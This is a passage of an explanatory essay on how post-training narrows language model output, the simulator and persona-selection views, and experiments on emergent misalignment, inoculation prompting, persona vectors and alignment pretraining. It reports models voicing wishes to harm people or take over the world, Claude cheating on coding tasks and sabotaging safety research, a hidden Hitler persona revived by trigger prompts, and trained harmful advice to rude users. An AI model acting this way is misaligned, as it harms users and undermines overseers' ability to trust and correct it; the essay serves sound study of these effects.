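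Base models are also poor random number generators. The three that Jang and colleagues tested alongside their chat versions all did badly on two tasks with five options of unequal probability. Llama 3.1 8B's chat version did better than its base on the 70/30 task, but on average the chat version did worse in every pair.

A model can also lose variety because it makes fewer mistakes, which is an improvement. To separate this effect from a narrower range of correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct outputs only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57% to 64% for mathematics and under 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On story prompts, the effective number of different stories in 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a judge model chose the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

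### Which part of post-training causes it

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety at each stage of Olmo 3's post-training, averaged over 15 tasks. The preference stage used direct preference optimization. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity:

| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
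| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version learned from the responses of only two other models, while the Instruct version used a wider range of sources. This probably explains why Think lost more variety in instruction tuning and had little left to lose afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from Think's tuned checkpoint and regained some variety from there. Switching off Think's reasoning at inference did not restore the variety.

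Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity, but they solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

Other studies disagree about which training stage causes the decline. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and preference training destroyed it. In OLMo 2, Jang and colleagues found that the error on their random-choice tasks grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321, 0.411 and finally 0.442. Extra training alone doesn't seem to be the cause, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, did slightly better than the original base model.

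The disagreement makes sense if the training data matter as much as the method. In one case that is unusually easy to trace, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* links a stock story about someone called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

Preference training can also narrow a model when the data are varied. Under the usual objective, reward minus a β-weighted penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀, the best possible model gives each response y to a prompt x a probability

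π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose two responses start out equally likely, one scores 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. The higher-scoring response becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other, so a slight preference can almost eliminate an acceptable alternative.

The people who judge responses may make this worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer text that feels familiar. If the reward includes a bonus of a × log π₀(y | x) for typical text, the formula raises the starting probability to the power 1 + a/β. When a equals β, every probability is squared before the rest of the reward has any effect, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 0.5. Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum, and the formula doesn't account for the losses during instruction tuning.

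### Prompts that bring back variety

Raising the temperature often can't help enough. On the 70/30 task, GPT-4o's scores for the two answers differed by more than 14. Getting a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Asking for many answers in one response works much better than asking for one at a time. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for a single random answer, including worked examples and a step-by-step sampling procedure, and the average error was never below 0.43. When they asked for a list of 20 answers or a table of probabilities instead, it fell to 0.03. A list with one item was as bad as an ordinary request, but five items were enough to bring the error to 0.20 or less on every task in a separate test. The model can produce a varied list because the earlier items are in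 its context when it writes the later ones, whereas separate calls have no record of each other's answers.

Verbalized Sampling applies the same idea to creative work. The user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and software draws one according to those probabilities. The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for many answers without probabilities, or worse. On one set of simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o had 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities.

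Some studies need a separate answer from each simulated person. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description between calls. On 100 opinion questions, this lowered the error against real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing spacing and punctuation had no effect. Asking once for the whole population's answers gave the lowest error, 0.22. For coin flips, *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that rewording the prompt did not reliably fix the model's bias. Having the model accept or reject proposed outcomes according to a written procedure reduced it.

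A wider range of answers isn't always better for the user. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) found that three leading chat models usually reassured people who asked for advice, while human replies on Reddit varied with the situation. Training models to imitate those human replies widened their range, but supportive replies often encouraged bad choices, and challenging ones often became cynical. Expert raters preferred the original model's replies.

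### Do chat models hide anything?

People who work with base models sometimes say that chat models hide what lies underneath. This is right in the sense that a chat model's usual answers leave out much that the model can still produce. When asked for a random answer, GPT-4o nearly always gives the same one, yet it can describe the correct distribution if asked. Claude Opus 4.6 can still write a programmer's notebook, although few users will ever see it do so.

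Post-training can create tendencies as well as suppress them, so the base model doesn't necessarily reveal what the assistant secretly believes. The coin-flip preference, for example, appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not in its base model. Marks and colleagues cite studies that found internal features specific to post-trained models, including some related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. In one study these were under 1% of the features, but even a small share could greatly affect behaviour.

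A base model's statements about itself need the same caution. Suppose a researcher writes the start of an interview with an AI, and the base model continues it by having the AI confess that it only pretends to obey. Interviews and stories about AI contain many such confessions, so the model would probably write one whether or not it was true of any system.

A researcher can check whether an answer depends on the document by putting the same question into other documents, such as a software company's help page or an interview with a retired bus driver. It does if the bus driver talks about a pension and the help page describes a cheerful product. An answer that stayed the same across unrelated documents would be more interesting, but it could still come from a phrase common in the training text.

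The confession might still be worth following up, because it describes a way an assistant could behave. The researcher would then give the chat model tasks in which it could disobey unnoticed and count how often it does.

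## Explaining outputs with the simulator view

When a base model writes an interview in which an AI confesses, the confession belongs to the AI character, and a different prompt could produce a denial. The simulator view applies this distinction between model and character to everything a base model writes. It treats the model as a rule for continuing text, and every narrator, speaker or machine in the text as something the rule generates.

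### Where the word came from

janus published *Simulators* in September 2022, after spending hundreds of hours with GPT-3. Most researchers at the time tested GPT-3 on short questions with known answers. janus mostly let it run, sometimes keeping one text going for hundreds of pages. Over that length, characters appear, argue and vanish when the scene changes, and the text carries on without them. janus says the word "simulator" was never a deliberate choice. It came out of hours of generating text, and janus calls the essay's arguments for it rationalisations.

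The existing terms for advanced AI described GPT-3 poorly. Astral Codex Ten explains that alignment theorists had imagined three kinds: an agent that pursues a built-in goal, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers questions. GPT-3 could write like any of them when the text called for it, but it responded badly to a direct order for a poem about trees.

### The rule and the characters

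janus's argument starts from training, which rewards a model for predicting its training text accurately, whether or not the text is true. A model that always wrote the truth would be bad at predicting a flat-earth forum.

Sampling then turns the predictor into a process that generates text one token at a time. janus compares this to physics, where fixed laws determine the probabilities of the world's next state from its current one. Here the state is the text so far, and the model plays the role of the laws.

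The simulator view distinguishes a rule from the things it generates. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule, and a pattern called a glider moves across the grid while the rule stays the same. janus calls the rule the simulator and the things it generates simulacra. A simulacrum can be a person, a storm or a computer's log.

This distinction changes how we should interpret a test result. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws of physics that governed the pen. Similarly, a wrong answer in GPT-3's text is evidence about one character in one document, and another character might have answered correctly. janus admits that the analogy is imperfect. The laws of physics don't contain exam answers, but a model's weights hold facts that its characters can use.

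### Characters with any aim

The orthogonality thesis, an older idea in alignment theory, is that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. janus adds the assumption that such agents can in principle be predicted, and arrives at the prediction orthogonality thesis, which is that a model trained to predict "can simulate agents who optimize toward any objectives". The simulated agents may pursue their aims well or badly, but no better than the model's ability allows. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) restates the thesis without that limit, which makes it too strong, because a model that can't play chess well can't simulate a grandmaster.

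The text therefore need not go the way any character wants. In an example from Bereska and Gavves, a good predictor gives a story's hero enemies, even though they harm the hero, because stories have enemies. Better prediction also does not make every character more capable. A model that improves at predicting a weak chess player gets better at reproducing the player's blunders.

The thesis covers what a predictor can simulate, but not how likely it is to do so. It also assumes that training produced a predictor rather than a system that predicts for some other reason. Even if the thesis is true, it offers limited reassurance about safety. Astral Codex Ten imagines someone asking for the best way to obtain paperclips. A model that took "best" literally might have to simulate something that cares only about paperclips, and the user might follow its advice.

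### Four questions about an output

In the debate that followed the essay, one defender condensed the view into a procedure: work out which real-world process most likely produced the text so far, then predict what that process would write next. The defender called this false if taken literally, because a model can't factor a huge number just because the text calls for the factors, but a good first approximation. For a puzzling output, it leads to four questions:

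- What kind of document does the text so far resemble?
- Who seems to be writing it?
- What would come next in such a document?
- Which other authors fit the evidence so far?

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has to think of an object and answer yes or no while the user guesses. The chatbot never commits to an object. Each answer rules some objects out, and any object consistent with the answers so far remains possible. The paper suggests that a model likewise keeps a range of characters possible, but it doesn't claim that the network contains an explicit list of them. A researcher can use branching to check whether the chatbot has committed to an object, by stopping the game after ten answers, generating 50 endings and counting how many different objects it reveals.

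The researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* (2023) gives the example of a newspaper story, datelined New York, that opens with a sighting of the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 gave about a 90% probability that the story came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The opening isn't enough to determine which of the paper's writers wrote it, or when.

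Suppose an *Onion* writer would follow this opening with a joke 95% of the time, and a real reporter 5% of the time. With a 90% probability of *The Onion*, the chance of a joke is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.86. About one continuation in seven will be serious, so a single serious continuation doesn't refute the *Onion* reading. If the model does write a joke, the probability of *The Onion* rises to over 99%, and jokes become more likely in the rest of the text.

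### A summary of a missing blog post

The alignment researcher Beth Barnes describes a suitable puzzle in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*. A prompt introduced a blog post about language models titled "The Future Of NLP" (natural language processing). It left out the post itself and went straight to a question about what the post said on the history of the field. The model answered that the post described rapid progress over the past few decades and mentioned uses such as machine translation. Barnes doesn't name the model, so anyone studying base models should first reproduce the effect on one.

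The prompt resembles a reading exercise on a web page, where the person writing the answers would have read the post and would then summarise it. The post is missing, but Barnes points out that training data contain many documents with missing text, because the text was in an image or the developers' software removed it. On this reading, the model is continuing a damaged copy of an ordinary document.

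Another author fits just as well. People who set reading exercises rarely ask about something the text doesn't cover, so the question itself implies that an answer exists. The two readings agree about Barnes's prompt but disagree about others:

| Prompt | If the post seems lost | If the question implies an answer |
|---|---|---|
| A title, then the question | Invents a summary | Invents a summary |
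| The same, introduced as the "entire text" of a post | Invents less often | Invents about as often |
| A complete short article on brewing coffee, then a question about what it says on coffee's history | Rarely invents | Invents often |

The second prompt comes from a commenter who said that Barnes's version would have fooled a human too, and that "entire text" would have made the situation clear. It is a weak test because software can strip content even from a post that called itself complete. The third prompt is a better test because the article is visibly there. Another commenter suggested asking what an article on coffee says about Hogwarts, but such an odd question might look like a trick and prompt a denial for that reason.

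With 100 continuations per prompt, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance. If the model invents a history of coffee as often as it invented the blog post, the lost-text reading doesn't hold for that model.

Both readings could also be wrong, because the model may be unable to tell whether a passage is present. Barnes doubts this, since copying a quotation from the prompt and making one up should involve very different activity in the network. A few-shot prompt can test it with solved examples, some with a passage and some without, where the answer for those without one is "The text is missing." If the model then sorts new cases correctly, it could already tell whether a passage was present.

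### Does "simulator" add anything to "predictor"?

Barnes was sceptical that the simulator view adds much. Barnes thought it was enough to say that a model predicts which token would come next in the training data, and that researchers should think hard about what those data contain.

*You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* (2023) supports this with film reviews that ChatGPT wrote in the voices of truthful characters, such as Spock from *Star Trek*. The films don't exist, so an honest Spock should say he doesn't know them, but ChatGPT's Spock reviewed them. People's habits online explain this better than Spock's honesty does. People who haven't seen a film rarely post to say so, so questions about films mostly get opinions in reply.

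Commenters defended the simulator view by suggesting that ChatGPT may have been simulating people who had seen the film, or a Spock in a world where the film exists. One of them then conceded that this kind of defense works in essentially every case. That is a real weakness, because an explanation that fits any output can't be used to predict which one will occur. But "next-token predictor" has the same problem, since whatever a model writes was a possible next token. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the phrase names a task rather than the kind of system that results. It draws a comparison with the theory that the human brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensation and builds a model of the world in the process.

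The word "simulator" does add a reminder that the training text had many authors, so a model's behaviour should change with whoever seems to be writing. A defender of janus's essay contrasted this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. Given the first twenty moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero won't continue in Carlsen's style, because its training rewarded only winning, but a base model trained on enough chess games might. People could draw the same conclusion from the word "predictor", but those who used it often didn't.

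### Predicting text is not simulating the world

Training doesn't determine what should follow a prompt that never appeared in the data. If the prompt describes an expensive experiment that nobody has run, the most likely continuation is a result that someone would have made up. Barnes had met people who imagined hacking a computer by having a perfect language model imitate its terminal and print out the secret files, but training doesn't determine what those files contain either.

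Some supporters did make strong claims about the world. Bereska and Gavves proposed that a text predictor, if optimised strongly enough, "will simulate the causal processes underlying the text creation". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment theorists, gives an example that counts against this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, as in "8051, 83, 97". The person who made the list picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that has seen only "8051" must find the factors, which is much harder than multiplying them when the numbers are large. Imitating the writer's steps in order doesn't help, because the writer started with the factors, which the model has to predict.

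Predicting someone's exact words can take more ability than writing them. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who foresees and performs every mistake a person will make, without necessarily being prone to those mistakes herself. So the fact that a model imitates people doesn't mean it can't exceed them. Yudkowsky concludes that GPT models are neither imitators nor simulators. Commenters replied that the argument establishes what the training task is, but not how the trained model works.

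*LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes two critics who went further. Habryka said that the essay's core thesis is wrong, and Turner said that talk of "simulating stuff" can give a false sense of understanding. Defenders answered that janus made no claim about the network's internal workings. On their reading, the simulation is the text, which advances one token at a time, and the model can choose each token by any method.

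That version is easier to defend, but the essay's wording encouraged the stronger one. A commenter on Greenblatt's post counted 47 uses of the word "physics" in the essay and said only the first few were clearly metaphorical. Greenblatt also objects that "simulation" suggests one definite course of events, whereas the model's prediction averages over many possible authors.

### Outputs that no author would write

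Some outputs have no plausible author. After "natural language processin", the small Llama model would almost always leave off the "g". No writer would do this, and the way the model's vocabulary divides words completely explains the error.

Greenblatt shows that even an excellent predictor can write text unlike anything in its training data. Take a good model and add a marker token that never occurs in real text. Give the marker a 1% chance at every step, and once it has appeared, have the model repeat it forever. On real text, this raises the loss by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 per token, compared with an average of about 2.5 for human text in the GPT-2 experiment. But a generated text of 1,000 tokens will contain the marker with probability

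1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

The model could do anything after the marker without changing its score, because that case never occurs in the training data. The example is artificial, but real models also drift. Barnes expects errors to build up in long generations until the text no longer resembles what the model learned from. Greenblatt saw models fall into repetition even at temperature 1, but was not confident of the interpretation.

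Marks and colleagues suggest a way to sort such cases. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. The number could also serve some purpose unrelated to the character, such as sending a coded message to readers. Only this last explanation would count against the idea that the author is trying to portray a character. They apply the same reasoning to chat models' strange mistakes and attribute most of them to limited ability.

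"Limited ability" can explain away any failure, so it needs a test. A mistake that belongs to the character should disappear when the text is presented as an expert's work, while one that comes from the model should persist whoever the supposed author is, and become rarer in larger models. GPT-3 kept giving the wrong answer of 27 for f(f(3)) through two changes of frame, which suggests the mistake came from the model, whereas von Neumann's silent stare came from the story.

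### Could a predictor have aims of its own?

janus sees no reason for pretraining to produce an agent that cares about predicting text. Such an agent should want text to be easy to predict, and should resist being switched off. But a model in pretraining doesn't act on its predictions, so training never rewards it for their consequences. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a person paid to predict the contents of a lost manuscript might phone the librarian at Oxford, but GPT-3 only computes the next token, even if it could describe how to make the call.

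A model can't reduce its training loss by steering towards text that is easier to predict. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next, and the first would make the rest of the document easier to predict. A model that gives each word 50% has an expected loss of 0.693. Favouring the first word by 60% to 40% raises this to 0.714. Later tokens get no easier to predict, because in training the next token comes from the document, whichever word the model favoured. Barnes adds that the network's computation at one token can still help it predict later ones. This is a kind of planning, but training still doesn't reward the model for distorting its predictions.

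The argument shows that pretraining doesn't reward such aims, but it doesn't rule them out. Greenblatt's marker illustrates that a good score doesn't fully determine how a model behaves on generated text. Barnes also describes a speculative way such aims could arise. A model that knows a lot about language models might come to treat a text as the output of one that is trying to predict accurately, and continue it on that basis. The simulated predictor and the real one would then be hard to tell apart. The argument also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which does reward the results of generated text.

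*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes some direct tests. One is to tell the model that outputting a certain meaningless string will alter the computer it runs on and give it more of what it is thought to want. If a base model wrote the string, the result would be ambiguous, because a story about a computer that receives such an offer may well continue with the computer accepting. A researcher would need a control, such as a story that offers the computer something no predictor would want. If the model writes the string equally often in both cases, it is probably just continuing the story.

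### Which parts make predictions

The simulator view makes testable claims about behaviour. Changing the evidence about who is writing should change what the model writes, including its mistakes. The range of characters it might write should narrow as the text supplies more evidence. A model should also be able to write characters with opposite aims about equally well, if their tasks are equally hard. It would be evidence against prediction orthogonality if a capable base model could plan a rescue but never an equally simple theft, even in documents that plainly called for one.

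*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) tests the first claim on a chat model. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents that said Qwen3 holds a false belief and also gave the correct fact. If the model merely predicts what Qwen3 would say, it should repeat the false belief when its instructions call it Qwen3 and give the correct fact when they call it Claude.

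When told "You are Qwen3", the model repeated harmless errors about biochemistry more often, but only moderately. It repeated harmful errors, such as one about when a toxic gas can form, much less. The effect disappeared when the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. They consider the result mostly negative for the predictor hypothesis, and note that the model may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a part.

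This is weak evidence about base models, for which the prediction is firmer. A researcher could have a base model continue two newspaper columns, one by an astronomer and one by an invented columnist who wrongly believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If the prompt made the columnist's error clear and the columnist's next article still got the fact right as often as the astronomer's did, the simulator view would have failed an easy test.

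Other parts of the view are vocabulary. Any output can count as a simulation of something, so no experiment could show that a model "is" a simulator. *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (Petillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) treats "simulator", "agent" and "tool" as lenses for looking at the same model. The word "simulacrum" helps people avoid attributing a character's beliefs to the whole model, but it doesn't help predict which character will appear. To predict that, the researcher has to name a likely author and write down what that author would do with the next prompt before running it.

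## Predicting assistants with the persona view

janus developed the simulator view for base models, whose characters come and go with the text. Someone who uses a chat model meets much the same character every time. The persona view holds that post-training selects this character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can write. If this is right, people can predict how training will change an assistant by asking what each training example implies about its character.

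### How the idea reached chat models

Later in 2022, Jacob Andreas described language models as models of agents, because predicting a text well involves inferring what its writer believes and wants. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues extended the idea to chatbots in their paper on role play, which also described the game of twenty questions. They argued that people can say a chatbot lied, as they might say of a character in a play, without claiming that the network itself meant to deceive anyone.

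In June 2025, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked what sort of character the Assistant was. When Anthropic's researchers wrote their 14 sample conversations in 2021, there were almost no real assistants of this kind for a model to have read about, and the conversations left most of the character undefined. nostalgebraist called this gap "the void". A predictor has to fill it with something, and since ChatGPT's release people have written a great deal online about chatbots, including warnings that they will turn on their makers. nostalgebraist wanted developers to describe the character they hoped for in as much detail as these risks, but did not want researchers to stop discussing the risks.

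### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues named these ideas the persona selection model and stated them more exactly. Under this model, pretraining teaches a network a distribution over personas, including many guesses about what the "Assistant" in a transcript might be like. Each post-training example, consisting of a prompt and a response, is evidence that raises the probability of personas that would have responded that way and lowers the probability of the rest. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. The traits of the persona that emerges largely determine how the assistant behaves.

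Under the persona view, one can predict the effect of training on a prompt x and response y by asking what sort of character would say y in response to x. The Assistant should become more like that character.

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant's traits explain everything. Post-training can teach new skills, such as using a developer's own format for calling tools, which no character in the pretraining data could have known. The Assistant can also vary with context. For example, a chat model can grant a harmful request after a long prompt full of conversations in which an assistant grants such requests, because those conversations are strong evidence that this Assistant complies.

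If h stands for a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, the update has the form of Bayes' rule:

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h)

Suppose x is an ordinary coding request and y is code with a security hole that nobody asked for. With three possible characters and invented numbers, the update looks like this:

| Character | Before training | Chance of writing such code | After 1 example | After 3 examples |
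|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 97% | 1% | 55% | 0.1% |
| Careless | 2.5% | 20% | 28% | 16% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 60% | 17% | 84% |

The careless programmer starts out five times as likely as the malicious one, but the malicious one is three times as likely to write each example. After a few examples, the malicious programmer is therefore far more likely. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to test a scanner, all three characters would have supplied it about equally often, so the example would barely change the probabilities.

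### Broad misalignment from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained chat models to answer simple coding requests with insecure code. When users then asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the reported rates as roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

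*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The persona view explains this well, since someone who writes insecure code for a lesson needn't be malicious.

Developers can prevent the problem by using the same effect, a technique called inoculation prompting. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Marks and colleagues report that explicitly asking Claude to cheat during training stopped it from expressing this desire. They compare a child who learns to bully with one who learns the part of a bully in a school play. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production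 setting.

But the same paper found that inoculation can hide misalignment instead of removing it. In one experiment, training had given a model a Hitler persona. After inoculation, the persona stayed hidden until certain prompts brought it back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The persona view has trouble explaining why the second prompt works, because an instruction to stay in character is poor evidence that the Assistant is Hitler. A learned association with the wording of the inoculation prompt explains this better.

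Other cases of surprising generalisation fit the persona view more easily. One model learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were still the 19th century, saying the United States had 38 states. Another learned to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, but behaved like the evil one of the first film when told the year was 1984, when that film is set.

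A commenter on Marks and colleagues' essay objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most insecure code, the commenter argued, comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. If training on it had left the models harmless, the theory's supporters could have said that the models had correctly inferred that the programmers were incompetent.

One of the essay's authors replied that the training data don't look like ordinary carelessness. The model fills in a few lines of a template, and those lines always contain a vulnerability. The author estimates that about one example in six adds an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. The two sides disagree about the table's third column. If careless and malicious programmers were equally likely to write such code, carelessness would remain five times as likely as malice after any number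 of examples. The author has the stronger argument, but the critic's request for surprising predictions made in advance is reasonable. The critic also admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

The table also gives a reason not to take the Bayesian version literally. Under exact Bayesian updating, a few hundred such examples would make malice almost certain, yet GPT-4o still gave aligned answers most of the time. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to say that training on examples is simply conditioning on them.

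Harmful training may also damage the range of characters a model can play, which selecting a darker character would not do by itself. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had models answer questionnaires as various people and found that those trained on harmful data expressed the personas in a coarser, more binary way.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant axis

If training selects among existing characters, researchers should be able to find traces of those characters inside the network. A common method records the network's activity while it writes responses that show a trait and responses that don't, then takes the difference:

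v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The result is a persona vector. Adding a multiple of v to the network's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Marks and colleagues describe work by Runjin Chen and colleagues, who found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Instructions, examples in the prompt and training data all moved models along the same vectors. This is a good reason to think of training as something like a permanent prompt.

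Some of these representations come from pretraining. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from early pretraining checkpoints and found that they still steered the finished chat model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions were as easy to detect in the activity of base models as in that of instruction-tuned ones.

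Interventions give stronger evidence than such similarities. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in a model before any harmful training. Removing them from the model's activations throughout that training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the model without that training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. So in this model, a structure that existed before the harmful training was necessary for broad misalignment and sufficient to cause it.

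Christina Lu and colleagues compared network activity across many roles and found a direction they called the Assistant axis. The Assistant lies at one extreme, near helpful human professionals. Steering a chat model toward the other extreme seems to make it stop identifying itself as an AI, and emotional conversations can make it drift in that direction without steering. The same axis exists in the matching base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

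This supports the claim that the Assistant grew out of existing characters, but Marks and colleagues note that the evidence may be biased. If structures inherited from pretraining are easier to interpret than those that post-training creates, researchers would find a disproportionate number of inherited ones.

One recent result is hard to square with the idea that only the evidence in the examples matters. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five chat models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared in others. The two rates followed a simple rule:

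Φ⁻¹(rate in the other field) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β shows how quickly the trait spreads as the model learns it. When training could change every layer, one line fitted all five models closely for each of 14 pairs of fields. A line fitted without one of the models also predicted that model's rates, very well for sycophancy (a median R² of 0.94) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67).

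The slope changed when training could alter only three neighbouring layers. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The examples were the same, so they implied the same things about the Assistant's character, yet the trait spread differently. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. The persona view predicts that traits will spread, but it can't predict either of these details.

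### Stories about AI in the training data

nostalgebraist's argument implies that text about AI should affect how an assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues give a vivid example. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", and Claude continued with "making paperclips". Nothing in Claude's post-training is likely to have rewarded that goal, but it is a standard one in stories about dangerous AI. Since the opening demanded a secret goal, the answer shows where the model found one, not that Claude has it.

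Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the argument with a controlled experiment. They trained four versions of a base model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One had ordinary web text, and one had most text about AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AIs faced with a dilemma chose either badly or well. Each model then had to say what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios with two options, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often the base models picked the misaligned option:

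| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model supports nostalgebraist most directly, since it was trained on no special documents and still made better choices than the ordinary model. Good examples helped far more than filtering did. Bad examples had only a small effect, perhaps because the web already contained plenty of them, and that effect didn't extend to scenarios the documents had not covered.

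Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the one with good examples 9%. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, although Marks and colleagues cite this study as showing that descriptions of malign AIs lead to a more malign assistant. Only some versions that received the documents late in training stayed worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. These results come from small models, a single training run for each condition and two-option questions.

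The good examples also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. This result seems consistent with the persona view. In the Bayesian table, each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice over honesty by 60, so a single extra example would outweigh a prior ten times more favourable to honesty.

Another experiment suggests that testing only the base model can miss the effect of such data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) included documents about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

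### Quirks learned from human characters

The effects of training on stories that don't mention AI are harder for the persona view to explain. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. In ordinary chats, the trained model gave subtly harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. After training only on harmless stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

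In a second experiment, the helpers in the stories gave good advice about spreadsheets, and only descriptions of their body language hinted that they loved or hated the work. Another chat model, Kimi-K2.6, chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 43% of the time after neutral stories, 66% after stories with helpers who liked spreadsheets, and 16% after stories with helpers who didn't.

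The Assistant learned most from characters who resembled it. In one set of stories, when characters were told not to do something, helpful ones began talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. The experimenters swapped the quirks between the two groups to check that the bee quirk was not simply easier to learn. The Assistant also picked up quirks more often from characters with mugs or sweatshirts from elite universities than from characters with those of other universities (49.6% against 21.7%), although only the university's name differed.

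Someone who applied the persona selection method to these stories in advance would have had no reason to expect bees. A character who writes a story when asked is an obliging writer, and nothing about that connects to bees. The stories give no direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and the pretraining data is unlikely to have contained a character with this quirk. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the network instead learned to link a situation to a behaviour and applied the link wherever its internal state was similar enough.

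A base model that learned from the same stories as plain documents showed largely the same pattern. This weakens one possible defense of the persona view, that the Assistant may have put something of itself into the helpful characters because it wrote the stories during training. The results fit a looser persona view, in which the Assistant shares its representations with the people it resembles. That version is harder to use for prediction because someone has to know in advance which resemblances count, and few people would have guessed that universities would matter.

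### Errors that no character would make

Chat models also make mistakes unlike those of any person or fictional character. Some have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". In one example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to say whether 3 + 5 = 8. It concluded in its reasoning that the equation was correct, but in its answer it called the equation incorrect, then correct, and apologised for the confusion.

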